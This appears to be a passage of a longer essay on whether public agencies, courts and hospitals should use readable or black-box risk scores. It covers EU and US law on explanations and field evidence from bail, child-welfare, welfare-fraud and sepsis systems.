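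A Dutch court struck down a system for detecting welfare fraud in February 2020. SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (System Risk Indication), linked records from many government agencies and flagged people for investigation. The government would not publish the model or its risk indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the District Court of The Hague that SyRI used a simple decision tree. The judges said they could not verify this and that people who were flagged could hardly defend themselves. They ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life.

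Publishing a short decision tree would have answered the objection about secrecy, but the court might still have ruled against SyRI because it was also troubled by how many kinds of personal data the law allowed the government to combine.

All three disputes concerned models that were secret but, as far as anyone knows, not very complicated, so they are strong evidence for disclosure but weak evidence about neural networks. Wexler describes a case involving a more elaborate program, TrueAllele, which analyses traces of DNA. The prosecution relied partly on it in the case against Billy Ray Johnson, who is serving life without parole in California for burglaries and sexual assaults that he says he did not commit. His lawyer offered to sign an order keeping the source code confidential, but the court still refused to let a defence expert see it. A five-line score could hardly replace such software.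 The expert needed access, and a court can order that for any model.

### What the law now requires

#### European data protection law

The EU's highest court considered the right to an explanation in Case C-203/22, which began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The information she received even suggested that her credit was very good, according to the full judgment on the free legal database BAILII.

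The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes the ruling of 27 February 2025. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm or listing every step in the calculation isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The company can't refuse on the grounds that its system is too complicated to explain.

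The ruling doesn't require an interpretable model. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a company can also produce for a black box. But the words "actually applied" seem to require an explanation that matches the real calculation. A plausible explanation from a second model that uses different variables, like the false explanation about race in Rudin's example, should not be enough. The duty would be easy to meet with a short scoring system, because its list of points is the real calculation and is simple enough to read.

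The court also rejected Austria's general exception for trade secrets. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. Johnson's lawyer had asked for something similar in California.

The right excludes many decisions made by the professionals discussed here, because it is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A doctor who considers a score along with her own examination probably falls outside the rule. Police and criminal justice are covered by a separate law, not the GDPR.

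#### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap, because it applies even when a person makes the final decision. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask the organization that made it to clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, welfare benefits and some uses in policing and courts. Most medical AI is high-risk under a different part of the Act, so patients will often not have this right. Article 86 does not restrict what kind of model the organization uses.

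It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). But an amendment that took effect in July postponed the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). There is a good argument that Article 86 already applies, because it belongs to the Act's chapter on enforcement, not to the obligations for developers and users. The opposing argument is that it depends on the high-risk category, and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator, describes the whole legal framework for that category as postponed. A welfare claimant who asks for an explanation before December 2027 may therefore first have to argue that Article 86 is in force.

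From then on, makers of high-risk systems must also make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A readable model is one way to do this, but the Act allows others, such as instructions and post hoc explanations.

#### The American test for medical software

A 2016 US law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must let doctors independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. In practice, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for something other than the readable reasons this condition seems to require.

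Faruq and Deoras (2026) set out the agency's January 2026 reading in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The software or its label should include the intended use, the required inputs, and a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, what data they used and how well the algorithm did in clinical tests. The output should include relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. Complicated and proprietary software can qualify if it comes with this information.

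Most of this resembles the "institutional explanations" that Theunissen and Browning proposed, and a doctor may not be able to tell from it why a particular patient's risk is 40%. The FDA accepts a black box here, and arguably doesn't require a full explanation of each prediction.

The FDA gives less weight to a model's form than to how doctors will use it. Faruq and Deoras give the example of a program that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency doesn't intend to regulate this program as a device, but it does regulate the same program if it predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, because a doctor in a hurry is more likely to follow the advice without checking it. Software that analyses medical images is also a device. Hospitals can still use a black box that is regulated as a device if the FDA has cleared it.

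### How often such failures occur

These cases can't show how many risk scores have a hidden fault or how many prisoners have a wrong entry on their form. Researchers, journalists and lawyers publish failures because they are striking. They rarely report that a black box worked as intended, or that a caseworker read a simple formula and missed an error in it.

Published cases can't show which kind of model fails more often, because some faults are easier to find than others. Suppose hospitals use 100 readable models and 100 black boxes, and ten of each have a serious fault. If people find eight of the faults in the readable models but only two in the black boxes, the readable models will seem to have four times as many serious faults. News coverage can distort the count in the other direction, since a secret formula makes a better story than a public one.

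A prison system could estimate how often COMPAS forms contain mistakes by checking every entry on 500 randomly chosen forms against the original records. If a quarter of the forms contained a mistake, the estimate would be accurate to within about four percentage points. Staff could then run the corrected forms through the software, without needing to see its weights, and count how many people moved to a different risk group.

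## Systems in use in courts, welfare agencies and hospitals

Professionals have largely ignored some scores whose formulas anyone can read, and have made good use of others that came without explanations. The strongest evidence that a score protected people comes from a randomized trial in which child-protection workers saw a score without an explanation. An explanation might have helped them even more, but the trial didn't test that.

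### A public score for bail

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, is about as open as a risk score can be. *How the PSA Works*, from a project that helps courts use the tool (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, or APPR), lists every fact the PSA uses and every point it assigns. Nine facts about the defendant's age, charge and record produce three results: a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court hearing, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a "violence flag" that is either present or absent.

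Only four of the nine facts affect the score for missing a hearing:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| A charge already pending at the time of the arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more |
| A missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 |

A total of 2 points becomes a score of 3, and totals of 3 and 4 both become a score of 4. Suppose a man has a pending charge, an earlier conviction and one missed hearing last year, which give him 4 points and a score of 4. His lawyer can work out in a minute how correcting the record would change his score. If the missed hearing was someone else's, his total falls to 2 and his score to 3. If it was his but took place three years ago, his total falls to 3 and his score stays at 4.

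APPR (2022) requires users to show the defendant's result on all nine facts, as well as the three scores, in every report. It also forbids staff to add up the points by hand, because people make mistakes. Each local court system draws up its own table matching scores to conditions of release, so two defendants with identical points may face different conditions in neighbouring counties.

#### Kentucky

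A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. It also made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson's study of more than a million criminal cases, found that judges changed how they set bail but often departed from the recommendations, and the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. These effects faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and new arrests before trial increased.

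Kentucky adopted the PSA only in 2013, so the early effects came from an older tool. But both tools added up points for a short list of facts, so complexity probably doesn't explain the judges' resistance.

The economist Albright used the Kentucky law to test two explanations of why recommendations influence judges. Recommendations might give judges information about a defendant's risk, or they might protect judges from blame, because people forgive a bad outcome more readily when a judge followed official advice. The new recommendations added nothing to what judges could already learn about risk, so they should have had no effect if only information mattered. But lenient bail became more common for lower-risk defendants, which supports the second explanation. Judges who want that protection need an official recommendation more than they need to see the weights.

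Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) tested the PSA by giving its reports to one Wisconsin judge in randomly chosen cases. The reports had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. One judge is a very small sample, but the result fits what Stevenson found across a whole state.

#### Virginia

Virginia's worksheet for non-violent felonies produces a simple risk score by adding up points for facts such as age, sex and criminal record. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

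Part of the reason is that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. This leniency looks like one of the bad exceptions Meehl warned about if reducing crime is the only aim, but a judge may reasonably think that a 19-year-old is both more likely to reoffend and less to blame. A readable score can show her that her decision differs from it because of age, though she still has to decide whether youth should count for or against the defendant.

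The judges Pruss interviewed in Pennsylvania ignored their state's score because they did not find it useful. Defendants can check an open formula, which is valuable in itself, but openness did not lead to lasting use by judges in these states.

### Allegheny County's screening tool

Allegheny County has published the method behind its Family Screening Tool, but the screeners who use the tool see very little of that method. In the first version, screeners saw a single number that could come from either of two models, one predicting whether a child would be removed from home and the other whether the child would be reported again.

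A family's report was flagged as "mandatory" only if a child scored 18 or more on the model that predicted removal. A screener could therefore see a 19 without the flag and then an 18 with it, with no explanation on the screen. This could happen when the 19 came from the model that predicted new reports.

#### Wrong scores, and what screeners did about them

A software fault then created an experiment that would have been unethical to run deliberately. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so that a family with a long history could appear to have none. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those screeners saw between August 2016 and December 2017.

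Screeners did take the tool into account. Before it arrived, they and their supervisors investigated 58% of the families who would have qualified for mandatory investigation, compared with 71% afterwards. The overall share of reports investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county had no more investigators to send.

They also overrode the score, and did so more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of the families that the screen marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake, even though overriding a flag required a supervisor's approval. They did better with scores that were too low. Among families shown a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Of the families they visited in this range, investigators later opened cases for more than half of those whose score was too low and 15%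 of the rest.

These figures don't prove that screeners knew a score was wrong. A screener who hears a worrying story on the phone and reads a thick file may recommend an investigation whatever the score is, and so correct an error without noticing it. The recalculated scores also reflect some changes after the call, such as a different adult becoming the suspected perpetrator, though De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered less than the faulty queries.

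The screeners could protect families from the fault because they still had the original records and had learned their job before the tool existed. A new screener who has always worked with a score might rely on it more.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the screen showed neither an explanation of the score nor the values that went into it. If it had listed "earlier reports: 0" for a family with six, someone might have discovered the fault within days. But a list of facts might also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the file, and then they would have missed the six reports anyway. The apartment experiments give some reason to take this second possibility seriously.

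#### Later versions

For the second version of its child welfare risk model, Allegheny County compared ordinary logistic regression with three other methods, including random forests and XGBoost, and published the weighted variables. It adopted LASSO, a form of regression that sets many of the weights to zero. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county also stopped predicting new reports, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Reading the weights wouldn't necessarily have revealed this problem, because it lay in the choice of outcome to predict.

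The newer version shows screeners even less for families at either end of the scale, replacing the number with a label, "high risk" or "low risk" protocol. Screeners see only this label in those cases, although the public can study a list of weights.

It is hard to tell whether the new model was better. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) reports that the county investigated more high-risk neglect reports after introducing it, but the share of investigated families accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. The model may have sent investigators to the wrong families, but changes in policy probably explain part of the drop, because acceptance also fell for abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score.

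#### Race and the default

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, used records from 2010 to 2020 to test whether the tool treated Black families worse than screeners had on their own. Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

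Vaithianathan led the tool's development, so independent confirmation would be welcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a shorter period and found that the tool did not significantly change racial disparities. According to a Talking Machines summary of the glitch research, disparities were much smaller in the screeners' decisions than they would have been under the algorithm alone.

The narrowing that Rittenhouse and colleagues found came mainly from high-risk reports, where the software recommends an investigation by default. Defaults don't always have this effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

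Rittenhouse and colleagues also mention that screeners never learned what became of the families they had decided about. The hope that regular users will learn where a readable model goes wrong depends on their seeing such outcomes, so showing the Allegheny screeners a formula would not have been enough.

### Two randomized trials in child protection

To find out whether a score makes children safer, researchers have to compare families whose workers had the score with similar families whose workers didn't. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial that did this for 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday, teams of about five workers discussed new reports and decided which families to investigate. A computer randomly assigned each family to have its scores available or hidden, and families who were reported again stayed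 in the same group.

The tool resembled Allegheny's. A LASSO model with several hundred possible inputs gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. A score of 1 meant a risk below 0.5%, 15 meant 14%, and 20 meant 48%. Workers knew what kinds of facts went in and could look up nearly all of them. They received no explanation of why a particular child's score was high, and the county and the designers had agreed not to disclose which inputs the model had kept.

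Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Hospital records are a good measure because the model's developers had never used them and caseworkers don't write them. Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect into an index of harm, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the tool. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers had specified the six measures in advance but not how to combine them.

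Access to scores had its largest effect on the children who suffered most. It cut the share of children in the worst 1% of the index by 60%, from about 1.5% to 0.6%. If the two groups were equal in size, that is roughly 34 children in the group without scores and 14 in the group with them. These numbers are small, and the researchers had not planned this comparison, but chance would not easily produce so large a difference.

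#### How a bare number could help

With scores available, the workers chose differently among families at a given level of risk. They more often investigated children who were coming to harm and less often investigated children in better health. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed the same, and they investigated no more of the high-scoring children than before.

Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' discussion notes. Teams that had a score seemed to pay more attention to information the model didn't include, such as who was living in the home and what had changed recently. The model summarized the family's history but did not use the new allegation. A team that no longer had to piece together ten years of records could spend its few minutes discussing what the caller had just said.

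If this is right, workers benefited from knowing what the model left out, and they needed only a list of its inputs to know it. A breakdown of each score might have helped them further, but it might also have led them to focus again on the history that the score had let them set aside.

The trial also provided the kind of evidence London demands, which is about outcomes rather than accuracy. It did so for a model that gave no reasons and that workers were free to disregard. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they couldn't test this directly because the county couldn't legally let a computer decide.

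#### Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. This time supervisors received the score and used it to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more of them entered foster care, while little changed for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

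Fewer reports are weaker evidence of safety than fewer injuries, because a child in foster care has left the home that people had been reporting. The two trials also suggest different ways a score can work. Northampton's supervisors acted more strongly on high scores, whereas Colorado's teams made better choices without responding more strongly to high scores. Both trials randomized access to a score, so neither measured what a more readable score would have added.

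### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam chose an interpretable model from the start for its Smart Check system. The system was meant to select welfare applications for closer review, a job caseworkers had been doing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did investigate. Investigators can ask for bank statements or visit an applicant's home, so a wrong flag can distress applicants and delay money they urgently need.

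The model was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), whose curves a reader can inspect one at a time. It used 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city gave reporters several versions of the model, and they could invent applicants and see how the model scored them.

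#### What the model learned from

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It learned to predict which cases staff had labelled "investigation worthy", a label that officials admitted staff had applied subjectively. Like a parole formula trained on an officer's ratings, the model could copy any bias against foreigners in those labels, through any of the 15 facts that differed between foreigners and Dutch citizens. A curve that accurately showed how the model used one of those facts would then include the bias.

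The training cases also differed greatly from ordinary applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than 50% of the training cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

The system flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. As a simplified example, suppose half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of real applicants do, and the two groups are otherwise alike. The odds that a case deserves investigation are then 1 to 1 in training and about 1 to 13 among real applicants, so a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real chance of only about 9%. For the cutoff to correspond to a 56% chance, it would have to be about 0.94.

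Developers can correct this by raising the cutoff or by subtracting a constant from every applicant's log-odds, and both corrections also work for a black box. To discover the problem, they have to know where the cases came from, because the curves keep the same shape whether 7% or 50% of applicants deserve investigation.

#### Choosing what counts as fair

The city ran its first model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had staff re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. It was biased against migrants by the measure the city had chosen. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much depended on that choice:

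| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Amsterdam wanted to spread needless investigations evenly, so it used the measure in the second row, on which non-Dutch applicants do worse. Dutch applicants do worse in the last row, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. When the groups differ in how often they deserve investigation, changing a model to improve the result in one row will generally worsen the result in another.

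To reduce the gap, the data scientists reweighted the training cases. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data had the label, compared with 40 of 100 Western applicants. Counting each labelled non-Western applicant as 0.83 of a case and each unlabelled one as 1.25 lowers the labelled share of that group to 50%. Swapping the two weights for Western applicants raises their labelled share to 50%. The model is then less likely to treat a fact as suspicious just because it is common among migrants.

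Reweighting nearly removed the difference between Western and non-Western applicants in the city's test. It also made the curves harder to interpret, because they now described historical data that had been deliberately adjusted. It didn't help groups the city hadn't targeted. Parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting made this worse.

#### The pilot

In mid-2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. The model also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one, although internal tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy.

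The official responsible for social affairs stopped the project in November 2023. The city put its cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultant. The project's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, still contains the claims from before the pilot, including that the model picks cases better than staff do.

The published accounts don't establish why the bias reversed, and chance may have contributed to the figure for women. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a 22% difference would mean about 132 women and 108 men were wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men. A longer pilot could have settled whether the gap was due to chance, and the project's manager wanted another year, but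 more people would have faced needless investigations.

#### What readability exposed

The Participation Council, an advisory group of benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to drop some variables that might introduce bias, and the city removed some, including age. People without statistical training could argue about those variables because the list was short and public. Outsiders could also test the model themselves.

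The form of the model had much less to do with the discovery of the bias. City staff and reporters found it by counting wrong flags in each group, which works equally well for a black box. Documents about how the city had built the system revealed the faulty labels and the mismatched training data. Amsterdam's openness made this scrutiny possible, and the city could have been just as open about a random forest.

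The algorithm's readability didn't persuade the council either. In 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that applies however easy the algorithm is to understand.

The bias continued after the city stopped the pilot and went back to its caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that they, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. The city understands their decisions less well than the model's, because nobody can plot a caseworker's judgement as 15 curves.

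### Sepsis alarms in hospitals

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, can kill patients quickly if doctors start treatment late. Many American hospitals use a sepsis alarm built into the medical record system sold by the software company Epic. Epic kept the alarm's formula secret but reported good accuracy, with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a proprietary sepsis alarm on 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The software's AUC was 0.63. At the cutoff they tested, it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight of its alarms were false.

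Epic's model was a penalized logistic regression. Like COMPAS, it was secret but not especially complicated. The researchers found its weakness without the formula, by comparing its alarms with what happened to patients. Ghassemi and her co-authors recommend this kind of validation in place of explanations. But hospitals had used the alarm for years before anyone published such a test, and doctors at the bedside had no good way to tell which alarms to believe.

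In a later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues tested the alarm's predictions for about 77,000 patients at the same university's hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Some of the alarm's apparent accuracy seems to have come from signs that doctors already suspected an infection, which limits how much it could do to alert them.

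A public list of weights could have revealed this sooner if it included points for ordering tests or drugs. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures are for an older version.

#### A complex system that doctors used

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. It uses a complex machine-learning model, but doctors responded to its alerts. Katharine Henry and colleagues reported in 2022 that doctors or other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated.

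Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose doctor confirmed the alert within three hours than among the rest. The researchers didn't randomize how quickly doctors responded, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with TREWS. For example, a doctor with fewer patients may confirm an alert sooner and also give better care in other ways. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in a company that sells the technology.

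*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry et al., 2022) reports interviews with 20 clinicians who used TREWS. Most didn't understand machine learning in any depth. They came to trust TREWS because they saw it work, colleagues they respected had endorsed it, and it left the decision to them. The screen showed doctors some of the patient information behind an alert, so TREWS is a black box with an explanation. The interviews can't show how much the explanation contributed to their trust.

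At Duke University, specially trained nurses monitored Sepsis Watch, a system built on a deep neural network, and telephoned the emergency doctor when a patient's risk was high. Mark Sendak and colleagues, who describe the project in *"The Human Body Is a Black Box"* (2020), focused on involving clinicians from the start, respecting their discretion and responding to their complaints, rather than on making the network interpretable. A doctor who doubts a call can at least ask what the nurse sees, and they can check the patient together.

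### The seizure score in use

The 2HELPS2B score is a readable model that helps doctors decide when to stop monitoring a patient for seizures. They already have to make this decision because hospitals have too few EEG machines and specialists to monitor every at-risk patient for days. Aaron Struck and colleagues (2020) tested the score on more than 2,000 new patients and turned it into a schedule meant to keep the chance of missing a later seizure below 5%. A patient with 0 points after an hour of recording could stop, one with 1 point needed 12 hours, and one with 2 or more needed at least 24.

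Rudin's team reported that two hospitals using the score cut monitoring time per patient by almost two thirds, which let them monitor nearly three times as many people. That would be a large practical benefit from adding up points for six facts. But the figures cover monitoring time, not how patients fared, and they come from people who helped create the score. They also don't separate the effect of seeing the points from that of having a schedule. A black box that recommended stopping after one hour might have saved just as much time if neurologists had been willing to follow it.

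The points may help most by encouraging that willingness, since a neurologist can check them before she disconnects a patient. But the research on the score's use doesn't test this.

### Has anyone randomized readability at work?

The open systems described here differ from the closed ones in much more than their formulas. A law imposed a score on Kentucky's judges, while Duke's doctors helped design theirs. A bail decision may become an issue at a judge's next election, but a neurologist who disconnects an EEG can reconnect it in the morning. Comparing such cases can show that readability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be used, but it can't show how much readability adds when everything else stays the same.

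None of the studies of courts, child welfare or hospitals described here randomly varied whether working professionals saw the reasons behind a score. The closest field experiment took place at a large fashion company, where employees decide how many of each product to send to each shop. Timothy DeStefano and colleagues describe it in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (2022). Employees received recommendations either from a model they could understand or from one they couldn't, and the two models performed about equally well.

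When demand was hard to predict, employees accepted more recommendations from the black box than from the readable model, and made better decisions with the black box. Interviews suggested this was because employees who could follow the readable model thought they had spotted its mistakes and corrected them, often wrongly. They also trusted the black box more, partly because respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

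Dawes, Faust and Meehl's research raised this risk. Experts who are given reasons for a prediction may find more grounds for making bad exceptions to it. However, the two models differed in more than readability, and the colleagues' involvement may explain part of the result. The fashion planners also had little private knowledge to add when guessing at next month's sales. A call screener who has just heard a child's teacher describe a bruise has information that the model lacks, which gives her a much better reason to overrule it.
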